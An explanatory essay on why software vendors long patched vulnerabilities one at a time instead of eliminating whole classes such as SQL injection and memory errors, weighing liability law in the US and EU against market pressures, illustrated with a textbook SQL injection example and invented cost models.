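# Why the software industry patched bugs one at a time for decades

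## Patching a bug and removing a kind of bug

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading other people's records or taking over the machine. Vendors, meaning the companies and volunteer projects that write and distribute software, often learn of a flaw only after release. They usually respond with an individual patch, which repairs the one known flaw but doesn't change the way of writing code that produced it. Flaws that share one type of coding mistake form a vulnerability class. For some classes, programmers have long known a class-level fix, which is a change of language, library, compiler or design that prevents the mistake. For decades vendors mostly kept patching individual flaws while the same classes recurred year after year. Researchers and officials disagree about why, and some people think the vendors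 chose sensibly.

### One login form

Most websites keep their accounts in a database and query it in a language called SQL. SQL injection is the class of flaw in which a visitor's typing becomes part of the command. Here is a login check, in Python, that has the flaw:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The program glues the visitor's name and password into an SQL command and sends it off. (A real site should store only a scrambled form of the password; the example leaves that out.) An attacker who enters the name `alice' -- x` and no password produces this:

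```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- x' AND password = ''
```

The quotation mark after "alice" closes the name early. Two dashes begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and the attacker logs in as Alice.

Suppose someone reports this. The vendor's programmer adds a line that doubles every quotation mark in the name, which is how SQL marks a quotation mark as ordinary text:

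```python
name = name.replace("'", "''")
```

The patch stops the reported attack, but the program still puts the password into the command the old way, so an attacker who types `' OR 'a'='a` into the password field gets in again. The programmer can patch that field too, but then has to patch the search page and any code a new colleague writes the same way.

Databases also accept queries with placeholders. The command and the visitor's text then travel separately, and the database never parses the text as SQL. Rewriting the login check with placeholders is a better repair, but it is still an individual patch, because the next page can go back to gluing. The class goes away only when programmers no longer have a function that accepts glued text:

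```python
def run(query: LiteralString, *values): ...

run("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?", name, password)  # accepted
run("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")                      # rejected
```

`LiteralString` is Python's type for text that a programmer wrote in the source code. A type checker, which examines code before it runs, rejects the last line because part of the query comes from a visitor. If the vendor requires that check and removes the old `db.execute`, programmers can no longer introduce an SQL injection vulnerability by accident.

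In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, Lord, Cable and Zabierek, three advisers at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describe the change as a shift from asking how to fix one defect to asking how to prevent every defect like it. They add that some companies appear to have eliminated SQL injection.

Memory safety is the larger and more expensive case. A program is memory-safe if it cannot read or write memory it should not touch. Most operating systems and browsers were written in C and C++, which don't guarantee this. If a C program sets aside room for 16 characters and copies in 40, the extra 24 overwrite adjacent memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker who chooses those characters well can control what the program does. Another common error is to keep using a block of memory after handing it back to the system.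 Java and Rust largely rule out both mistakes, Java by checking as the program runs and Rust by rejecting most of the offending code before it runs. Removing this kind of bug therefore means changing languages. Java has existed since 1995 but is poorly suited to operating systems. Rust is well suited to them, but its first stable release came only in 2015. A practical fix for low-level software is therefore only about a decade old, much newer than the fix for SQL injection.

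### How long the same flaws kept returning

Security specialists early on called the habit "penetrate and patch". Testers try to break into a system, and its developers repair the holes the testers find. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* that specialists had known about the method's difficulties since at least a report from the early 1970s by a different Anderson.

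Anderson also gave an arithmetical reason for them. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to hit it. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but has probably not found the attacker's bug. Anderson puts the defender's chance at 10%, though the hours he states give 1%, which strengthens his point. The argument assumes that different testers find different bugs. Where that is true, more patching helps very little, and Anderson saw few solutions, one of which was a single fix for many bugs. If half the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, the kind of overwriting just described, a new compiler might remove all of those.

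Twenty-five years later, CISA was still making the case for removing whole kinds of bug. In August 2026 it published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to what MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the standard list of weakness types, calls "stubborn weaknesses", types that have appeared in its yearly Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. The review also found that three of today's ten most common types would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of an "unforgivable" vulnerability, which is a well-documented mistake that offers an obvious line of attack and takes no skill to exploit. Lord and colleagues had earlier found that most of the thirteen "unforgivable" kinds of 2007 were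 still on MITRE's 2023 list of stubborn ones in some form.

The 41.5% is a rough measure. A Top 25 list always has 25 entries, so a type can stay on it while the number of flaws of that type falls. The catalogue is also incomplete. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026), a post for a firm that sells protection against unpatched flaws, repeats the 41.5% but notes that CISA added 245 vulnerabilities to the catalogue in 2025, while the research firm VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 884. Some recurring types, especially "improper input validation", are so broad that no single library or language would remove them.

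SQL injection is a clearer test because everyone agrees on the remedy. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, which ranks types of flaw by frequency and potential severity, puts it second, up from third. But it is missing from the top ten in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which covers only flaws that attackers have exploited. Three of those ten are other forms of injection, and three are memory-safety errors. The old classes of bug still cause much of the damage, though the most common flaw in the records may not be the one attackers use most.

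### The industry did more than patch

Vendors did more than patch bugs during those decades. In a 2024 post on memory safety, Google sorted the industry's efforts into three generations and proposed a further step.

Reactive patching came first. Developers waited for a flaw to surface, repaired it and shipped an update. Later, they accepted that flaws would remain and added mitigations to make them harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a secret value that the compiler places in memory just before the address an attacker wants to overwrite. An overflow that reaches the address overwrites the canary first, and the program detects the change and stops. Control-flow integrity restricts a running program to jumps its developers intended. Google has objected that such mitigations place a recurring burden on products, so security keeps competing with their other needs.

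The third generation tried to find flaws before attackers did. Fuzzing tools feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and check for failures, while sanitizers detect memory errors as they happen. Google, which built many of these tools, says teams need constant pressure to run them and act on the results. Researchers have also found vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code.

A further step is to build the rule into the language, the libraries and the automatic checks, as the `run` function above does for SQL. Google calls this Safe Coding and says it has already eliminated other classes of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open. Google's evidence for memory safety comes from Android, where the share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as new code moved to safer languages.

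This history deserves some suspicion because it ends with its author's preferred method, but the middle two generations were real work, and they complicate the contrast between patching a bug and removing a kind of bug. A canary acts on a whole class of flaw but removes none of the flaws. A fuzzer finds flaws faster, but each one still needs its own patch. Neither is a class-level fix as defined above. Vendors put off the last step, which stops programmers from making the mistake.

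### The vendor's cost comparison

Whether that step is worthwhile depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. The comparison below is simplified, uses invented numbers, and does not come from a published model.

Let a class-level fix cost the vendor K, once. Without it, r flaws of the class come to light every year. Each costs the vendor p to patch and costs users L, which covers break-ins as well as the hours their staff spend installing updates. The vendor bears only a share s of L, through lawsuits, refunds or customers who leave. Economists call the remainder, the part that falls on people who had no say in the decision, an externality. A cost next year also matters less to the vendor than a cost today, so each year counts for a fraction w of the year before. Over ten years the class-level fix pays for the vendor when

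K < r(p + sL) × (1 + w + w² + … + w⁹).

If K is $50 million, r is 40 flaws a year, p is $100,000, L is $5 million and w is 0.8, the weights in brackets add up to about 4.46, and the result depends only on s.

| Vendor's share of users' loss (s) | Vendor's cost per flaw | Vendor's cost per year | Ten-year sum | Cheaper for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150,000 | $6 million | about $27 million | patching singly |
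| 10% | $600,000 | $24 million | about $107 million | class-level fix |
| 100% | $5.1 million | $204 million | about $910 million | class-level fix |

With these numbers, removing the kind of bug becomes worthwhile for the vendor at a share of about 3.6%. A vendor at 1% is financially better off patching, even though its users lose $200 million a year. This would be true even for a more patient vendor. If it weighted each year at 0.95 of the last instead of 0.8, the sum at 1% would be about $48 million, still just short of K.

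The model overstates the benefit of the class-level fix by assuming that it works completely and at once. Using a new language for new code, for example, leaves the old code unchanged. The model also treats r as constant, although patching might gradually use up the supply of flaws.

Lord and colleagues believe that eliminating whole classes of bugs is likely to be cheaper for the manufacturer in the long run. In this report's terms, they think the inequality holds even at the small s that vendors actually face. They give no figures to support this. If they are right, it is harder to explain why so many vendors kept patching bugs one at a time.

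Each of the usual explanations is a claim about one term in the inequality. If the law seldom makes vendors pay for the harm their flaws do, s is close to zero. Buyers who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one also keep s low, because they do not switch vendors. If buyers reward whoever ships first, every month a class-level fix delays a release adds to K. The complaint that prevention earns no credit concerns r, because prevented flaws never appear and a manager finds it hard to claim them as savings. A disclosure system that numbers, publicises and pays for flaws one at a time lowers p and gives the vendor something to show for each patch. Old code raises K, sometimes enormously. Those who defend patching flaws singly argue that the inequality often fails even with accurate numbers, either because attackers never use most flaws, which makes the average L small, or because r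 falls as patches accumulate.

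## The view that vendors did not pay for the harm

When a bank's records show a cash withdrawal that the customer denies making, either the bank or the customer has to bear the loss. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reported in his 2001 paper that banks in the three European countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

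Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that the spending figures puzzled him for years, and that the economist Hal Varian gave him an explanation in 2000. Varian's explanation was moral hazard, the economists' term for the carelessness of people who don't bear the cost of their mistakes. The British banks spent a lot, but the law gave them little reason to spend it well.

Anderson concluded from this that, generally, trouble is likely wherever the party that could protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. This applies to users too. Varian had pointed out that a computer owner might pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using the machine to attack Amazon.

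Software vendors fit the rule well because they choose the language and the libraries, while their customers suffer the break-ins. This keeps s, the vendor's share of the loss, small. Anderson thought vendors also pushed ordinary costs onto users. He cited the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's claim that the support costs Microsoft left to its users greatly exceeded the company's turnover.

The bank comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways too. A bank also runs its own cash machines and can see the fraud in its accounts, while a software vendor sells to thousands of organisations that set up the product differently and may neglect it. The comparison is decent evidence that people take more care when they pay for failures, but weaker evidence that a vendor that had to pay would remove a whole class of flaw, since it might just patch faster.

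Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, has called for software liability since at least 2002. In *Information Security and Externalities*, he argues that a company fixes a problem when its chief executive cares about it, and that pressure on the balance sheet is the best way to make that happen. He objects to the network's owner paying the whole cost, but he doesn't want the vendor to pay for everything either, because the attacker, the author of the attack tool and the network's owner also share the blame.

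Jen Easterly, who directed CISA from 2021 to January 2025, also asked Congress to stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract, in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2023. Lord and Zabierek worked on the agency's Secure by Design guidance, which asks manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security. The guidance is voluntary, but Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* described it in October 2023 as a step towards making vendors liable.

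### How American law kept the share low

Vendors usually license software instead of selling it, and the licence typically disclaims responsibility for defects and caps damages at the price paid. American courts have enforced such terms. In *M. A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software*, a construction company used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers who had encountered it. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's remedy to the fee it had paid. The same sort of clause covers security flaws, though this bug was not one.

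Someone who has no useful claim under a contract can try tort law, which deals with wrongs outside contracts. But in many states, a person who has lost only money, without injury or damage to property, cannot recover it by showing negligence. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule, and most losses from computer break-ins are purely financial. After thieves stole card data from the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, credit unions had to cover fraudulent purchases and issue new cards. Their insurer sued BJ's, and in 2009 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the negligence claim because the losses were purely economic. BJ's was not a software vendor, but a vendor's customers lose money in the same way.

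Causation is another obstacle. A customer has to show that the attacker got in through the vendor's flaw rather than a stolen password, a badly configured server or another vendor's product, and often nobody knows which it was. Even when the route is clear, the vendor can argue that a criminal did the damage or that the customer had not installed the patch.

None of this brings s to zero. The Washington Legal Foundation (2004), an American group that opposed new liability, argued that developers did not work in a "liability-free zone" and were already liable for some flaws. Large buyers can also bargain. *Essays on Software Market*, a dissertation by Kim (2007), mentions companies that were demanding liability clauses from their vendors by 2002. But in the earlier example, the class-level fix becomes cheaper for the vendor when s reaches about 3.6%, so patching bugs one at a time is still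 cheaper at 1%, while the class-level fix is cheaper at 5%.

Other laws made break-ins more expensive, but usually for the company using the software rather than the vendor. Anderson notes that US breach notification rules made companies write to every customer whose data they had lost, and that writing to five million customers is expensive enough to interest insurers.

### What investors did

Disclosing a vulnerability could also lower a vendor's share price. An event study tests this by comparing a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* reports that a researcher named Hernández looked at companies that had disclosed vulnerabilities and found that their shares fell by 4% on average and recovered within a month. For 40% of the companies, the price didn't move.

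A lasting 4% fall would take $400 million off the value of a $10 billion vendor, 80 times the $5 million that one flaw costs users in the earlier example. If each flaw cost vendors that much, they would have had ample reason to remove whole classes of flaws, and the externality argument would fail. A recovery within a month suggests that investors expected no lasting cost. This evidence is not very strong, because other news also moves a share price over a month and an average can hide a few ruinous cases. Russian spies used SolarWinds' software to enter US government networks in 2020, and the company's share price was still recovering four months after the disclosure.

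A vendor's share price also tends to fall further when no patch is ready on the day a flaw is disclosed. This gives the vendor a reason to patch quickly, but no reason to investigate what caused the flaw.

### Moving the cost to the vendor

The Biden administration adopted the externality argument in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It proposed a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability, and a "safe harbour" that would protect vendors who followed secure development practices. No such law had passed when Biden left office in January 2025. In his last week, he ordered a plan to make the government's software suppliers send CISA evidence of secure development. President Trump cancelled that plan in June.

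The European Union went further with its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which counts software as a product whether or not it comes with a physical object. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Member states have to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the start date, so the rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 rather than after the 9th.

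Several articles deal with the obstacles that American claimants meet:

- A vendor cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person (Article 15).
- An attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the vendor's liability (Article 13).
- A court can order the vendor to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses (Articles 9 and 10).
- Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it, and the vendor then has to rebut the presumption (Article 10).

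But the Directive changes very little for the losses that fall under the economic loss rule. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can do so for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), an article by a law firm, adds that the rules do not cover pure economic loss or most software that one business sells to another.

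This excludes many of the attacks that the last section described. Suppose a thief uses SQL injection to copy a shop's customer database. The shop has no claim because it is a business. Most of the customers have no claim under the Directive either, because their data was leaked but not destroyed or corrupted. A family could claim if it lost its photographs to ransomware, which scrambles files and demands payment for the key. The vendor's share of the loss therefore rises sharply for some consumer software but hardly at all for the business systems where much of the money is.

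Britain may follow. A House of Lords committee recommended software liability in 2007, but the government rejected the idea that autumn. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's own strict liability rules. According to Legal 500, the consultation will close on 14 January 2027 and the final report will follow in late 2027.

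The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) works alongside the Directive, but through regulators instead of lawsuits. Its preamble comes close to stating the externality argument, since it lists widespread vulnerabilities and patchy security updates among the problems "adding costs for users and society". It also cites users' lack of information. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The heaviest fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

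### Whether the new rules reward more than patching

Suppose ransomware gets in through a memory-safety flaw in the program where a home user keeps family photographs. If the vendor has not yet found the flaw, the user may have a claim, because the product was arguably defective when it went on sale. The claim is stronger if the vendor knew about the flaw and sent no update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but Article 11 removes that defence where the product lacked an update necessary for its safety. If the vendor sent an update and the user ignored it for a year, a court may reduce the compensation because the user was at fault.

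A prompt patch protects the vendor against most later claims. Fixing the whole class of bugs adds protection only against claims from attacks that happen before the patch is ready. How much protection it adds depends on how often attackers exploit a bug before then, and on how courts decide what safety "a person is entitled to expect". Both are uncertain, and no court has yet applied the new rules.

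The vendor can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That should be difficult for a flaw like SQL injection, whose causes programmers have understood for decades, and it may soon be difficult for every other flaw too. Hans de Vries, chief cybersecurity officer at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued in May 2026 that AI scanning tools leave companies no excuse for not knowing about their own vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026) reports that he expects those who neglect secure design to face lawsuits. A vendor can respond by changing how it writes code, but scanning more and patching what the scanner finds is quicker.

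Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A vendor can therefore release a rewritten, memory-safe version without customers being able to use it alone as proof that the old one was defective. But the rule also protects a vendor that never rewrites anything, because a rival's rewritten product doesn't by itself prove that the vendor's own product is defective.

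The Cyber Resilience Act also leans towards patching. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) sets out the opening of the Act's technical annex, which requires products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. A vendor can meet the first of these duties by fixing known flaws. The annex begins with a broader duty to design products for a level of security that suits the risks. A regulator could read this as requiring, say, database libraries that reject queries built by joining strings together, but the wording does not force that reading. Courts must also presume that a product is defective when it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, so how regulators interpret the annex will affect lawsuits too.

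### Objections and replies

All software has bugs, and critics ask how many are too many. Jim Dempsey, an American lawyer, argues that existing frameworks for software development are too vague for courts to apply. He proposes sorting flaws into those a vendor should easily have found, those it could not reasonably have found, and a disputed middle group. Schneier endorses this approach in a post reproduced in Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024). He compares software with restaurants, which people still think should be liable for some cases of food poisoning even though no restaurant can remove every risk.

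Dempsey's sorting would do more to encourage class-level fixes than the European rules do. A flaw in a well-known class with a well-known remedy would most naturally go in the "easy" group, even if no one had reported that particular flaw. SQL injection would qualify, but memory errors in a program from the 1990s might not, because their remedy came later and costs much more.

Others object that blame is too widely shared for lawsuits to work. Schneier replies, in a post collected under *Entries Tagged "software liability"* on his site, that courts already divide responsibility for a car crash among the drivers, the car, the road and the weather. He is probably right about the principle, but evidence is harder to collect in software cases because an intruder may delete the logs, while a crashed car stays at the scene.

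The security specialist Dan Geer argued instead that users should bear the cost of the insecure code they run. The New Republic described his view at the end of a five-part series that argued for vendor liability. His argument has some force when a user has ignored a patch for months, but much less when no patch existed, because the user could have done little except choose another product.

A more practical worry is that a vendor that can defend itself by showing it followed a process may spend its money on documenting the process. Anderson had seen a version of this in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Under an earlier American scheme, the party that would rely on the product evaluated it, but under Common Criteria the vendor paid a commercial laboratory to do so. The Directive's strict liability rule is less open to this problem than a safe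 harbour because liability depends on the defect and not on the process.

Volunteers who give software away cannot afford lawsuits, and the European rules mostly spare them. The Directive leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such code into its own product may be liable for it. The Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on foundations and other bodies that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. Small firms get less relief. The Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small firm whose software it uses, but the injured person can still sue that firm.

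New duties will probably slow some releases too. A vendor that takes extra care on its own falls behind its rivals, but it falls less far behind if everyone who sells in Europe has the same duty. This is a reason to prefer a general rule to voluntary promises, even if every vendor means well.

### What the economic models find

Economists who have modelled vendor liability are less enthusiastic about it than the security specialists. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: the vendor pays for users' losses, the vendor pays users' patching costs, or the government sets a standard for security spending. In the paper's model, users who don't patch endanger other users, and patching takes each user time and money. The results depend heavily on the frequency of zero-day attacks, which occur before the vendor has released a patch.

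| Zero-day attacks | Vendor pays users' losses | Vendor pays users' patching costs | Government standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Can raise security spending and welfare | Full payment can be optimal | Can beat both kinds of payment |
| Common | Ineffective | Part payment helps if patching is cheap; ineffective if it is costly | Worse than part payment unless patching is costly |

In a shorter account, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August and Tunca more bluntly advise governments against making vendors pay for losses, because doing so usually reduces welfare. The vendor may invest more in security, but it also tends to raise the price so that fewer people use the product and fewer can claim. People who would have bought the software at the old price then go without.

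Kim's dissertation also concludes that, for a vendor with no competitors, legal liability guarantees neither better security nor a larger benefit to society. Such a vendor does not want to share its customers' risk voluntarily. If the government makes it share some of the risk, it has a reason to improve security, and more liability produces better security where each dollar of prevention avoids more loss. Government subsidies for customers' security spending make the vendor's product worse. Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, find that liability works only under certain conditions, which depend on how much losses vary among customers. Releasing patches can help however losses vary, if patches are cheap to make or install.

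These models describe simplified markets, often with a single vendor, and treat security as one quantity that the vendor can buy more or less of. They cannot show directly whether a liable vendor would patch bugs one at a time or remove a whole class of them. Kim's finding on cost-effective prevention still applies, however. Liability should work best where the class-level fix costs little relative to the harm it prevents, as with SQL injection, and worst where K is so large that even a high s doesn't make the fix worthwhile for the vendor.

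August and Tunca's second policy would influence the vendor's choice more directly than compensation for losses. Suppose that $1 million of the $5 million each flaw costs users in the earlier example is staff time spent installing the patch. If the vendor had to pay half of that $1 million and no other compensation, each flaw would cost it $600,000 instead of $100,000, enough to make the class-level fix cheaper. Each patch would give the vendor a reason to prevent further flaws, and nobody would have to prove who broke in or how. August and Tunca suggest arranging this through a discount for customers who commit to installing patches. A vendor might also save money by leaving flaws unpatched, so the policy would need to be combined with a duty to supply updates, such as the one in European law.

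A patch protects only the people who install it. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, used the Internet Archive's records to follow the web servers of more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018. All ran Apache, the most widely used server program. Of the organisations whose version had a severe known vulnerability, 76% had not installed the available fix after six months. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the records rely on version numbers and some distributors repair old versions without changing the number. Organisations did not update sooner after a severe flaw was disclosed, although those that used cloud hosting updated faster than others. A rule that rewards the vendor for releasing a patch on time would count most of these cases as successes.

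Making the vendor share the cost of patching would not have helped here either. Volunteers and a non-profit foundation write Apache and give it away, so there is no price to discount and no vendor to charge.

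## The view that buyers rewarded speed and could not see security

Some security economists think vendors kept patching bugs one at a time because of how customers bought software. Many vendors were racing a competitor, and customers rewarded the one that released first. Customers also couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so a vendor that delayed a release to remove a whole class of flaws would have lost sales and gained little in return.

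### Why arriving first mattered

Anderson argued in his 2001 paper that software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. One reason is network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Once developers expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote programs for the PC first. The larger choice of programs attracted more buyers, who attracted more developers.

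The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce, while each further copy costs almost nothing. If two vendors with similar products compete on price, they drive it towards zero and neither recovers what it spent. A vendor can avoid this if its customers cannot easily leave, and software customers often can't, because they would have to convert their files, retrain their staff and replace other programs. If leaving would cost a company $300 per employee, its vendor can charge almost $300 more per employee than an equally good rival and still keep the customer.

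These conditions make an early lead very valuable, and Anderson thought they explained the "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered the policy perfectly rational in many such markets, though cynics blamed Bill Gates's character. He also mentioned consultants whose clients wanted only as much security as they could get in a week for $10,000.

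Security could also drive away the outside developers a new platform needs. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but they were largely irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator rights. In Anderson's view, compulsory security would have made developers' work harder and so lowered the platform's value. The same reasoning would apply to any class-level fix that outside developers had to adopt, such as a requirement to use a memory-safe language.

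In the earlier cost comparison, a race raises K, the cost of the class-level fix. Suppose the fix costs $50 million to build, as before, and also delays the release enough to cut the vendor's chance of winning a $1 billion market by ten percentage points. The delay costs another $100 million on average, so K becomes $150 million. Patching costs $107 million for a vendor that bears 10% of its users' losses, so that vendor would now patch. It would have to bear about 15% of the losses before the class-level fix became cheaper, compared with 3.6% without the race.

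An early lead does not always last. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, counts more than a hundred web browsers that entered the market since 1990. Google's Chrome arrived in 2008, 13 years after Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and had 53% of the market by 2017. Browsers are free and open the same web pages, so switching is fairly easy. This fits Anderson's theory, in which switching costs protect the leader, but it also means the case for shipping early is much weaker in some markets than in others.

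### Selling first and fixing later

A vendor that releases early also needs a cheap way to fix its product afterwards. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a vendor that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it later. An earlier release contains more bugs. Patching is a fixed cost, because programmers write each repair once and can send it to a million customers for about the same price as to a thousand.

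In an invented example, a vendor that releases its software six months early can charge each customer $10 for the extra six months of use. The early version's bugs cost each customer $4 in lost work before the patches arrive, and customers who expect this pay $4 less, so the vendor gains $6 per customer. Patching the bugs after release costs the vendor $3 million more than fixing them beforehand, so releasing early is profitable if it has more than 500,000 customers. A kitchen appliance maker facing the same choice would lose $2 per customer by releasing early, because it would have to repair every appliance separately, at $8 each.

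| Customers | Software vendor's gain from early release | Appliance maker's gain from early release |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −$2.4 million | −$0.2 million |
| 500,000 | $0 | −$1 million |
| 5 million | $27 million | −$10 million |

The software vendor should release early if it has more than 500,000 customers. The appliance maker should wait if repairs cost $8 and release early if they cost $5, whatever the size of its market. *Sell First, Fix Later* draws this contrast between software and physical goods, concluding that market size has no effect on the quality of physical goods. The paper also concludes that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but spends more on support afterwards.

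Another result in the paper is that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which contradicts the popular story of vendors rushing bad products out of the door. The example suggests one possible reason. Suppose the extra six months are worth $16 to each customer, but the vendor can charge only $10 for them. After subtracting the $4 of lost work, early release gains society $12 per customer but gains the vendor only $6. Society's gain covers the extra cost of patching once there are 250,000 customers. A vendor with 400,000 customers would still lose $600,000 by releasing early, so it waits, even though society would gain $1.8 million.

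This example assumes that customers foresee the harm and pay less because of it, which is doubtful for security flaws. Suppose instead that the bugs cause $14 of damage per customer, including damage to other people, but customers foresee only $1 of it. The vendor now gains $9 per customer from early release, while society gains $2. With a million customers, early release makes the vendor a net $6 million and costs society a net $1 million. The finding that a monopolist is too cautious therefore applies to bugs in general, and it could easily reverse for flaws that victims don't foresee or that harm people who aren't customers.

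Competition brings the release forward. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in an earlier version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, added a second vendor to the model and found that the one whose product customers value more always enters the market sooner than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it also invests more in patching. Since the monopolist releases too late, customers benefit from some of this haste. Spending on patching and releasing early also reinforce each other in the model, because a vendor that can repair its product well has less to lose by releasing it early. Anything else that makes later repair cheaper, such as bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws privately), should also encourage early release.

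Customers can also act as testers when a vendor releases early. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, describe programs that automatically report their crashes to the vendor. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million such reports a day by 2010. In their model, the number of users grows over time, so a bug that the vendor finds soon after release does less damage than one that remains until the product is popular. But bugs also slow the product's spread and reduce customers' goodwill towards the vendor. More customer reporting does not always favour an earlier release, and in some cases the vendor should wait longer.

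Crash reports help less with security than with reliability, because ordinary use does not trigger many security bugs. A visitor to the login page described earlier would hardly ever type `' OR 'a'='a` by accident, and an attacker who types it on purpose does not report the result.

None of this explains why vendors fixed flaws one at a time. *Sell First, Fix Later* models a vendor that decides how many bugs to leave in its product. The bugs are all much alike, and the vendor cannot choose a library or language that prevents one kind of bug. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) come closer with a model in which vendors can invest before release to reduce potential vulnerabilities, but that investment could just as well be more testing. A vendor that tests version 1 for longer has to test version 2 again, while a vendor that removes the function for SQL commands assembled from pieces of text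 delays its product once and benefits in every later version. A model of a single release leaves out most of that benefit. It explains well why vendors postponed fixing bugs, but not why they didn't start on a fix for the whole class of bugs in version 2 once the product was on sale.

### Buyers who could not tell

The other half of Anderson's argument is that vendors would not have earned much from a secure version 2 either. He borrowed it from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. If buyers think their chances are even, the price starts at $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price falls to $1,000.

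With these numbers, a single lemon among 200 cars would be enough to keep the good cars off the market. The average car would be worth $2,990, and no owner would sell a $3,000 car for that. This happens because buyers and owners in the example value a good car equally. If buyers valued one at $3,500 and only one car in ten were a lemon, they would offer up to $3,250, and the good cars would sell. Hidden quality does the most damage where bad products are common, which fairly describes software security in 2001.

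A software vendor, unlike a car owner, decides how good its product will be. Suppose ten vendors sell similar products to equal numbers of customers. Removing a class of flaws would cost $20 per customer, and customers would pay $30 more for a product they knew to be free of it. But they can't tell the products apart, so they pay for the average quality. If one vendor removes the class, a tenth of the products sold are free of it, and all ten vendors can charge $3 more. The vendor that did the work loses $17 per customer, while the other nine gain $3. If all ten had done it, each would have gained $10 per customer.

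Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that the software market can be worse than a market for lemons, because sometimes even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. The seller of a used car usually knows more about its quality than the buyer does. A software vendor without that knowledge cannot prove to buyers that its product is secure, even if the vendor is honest.

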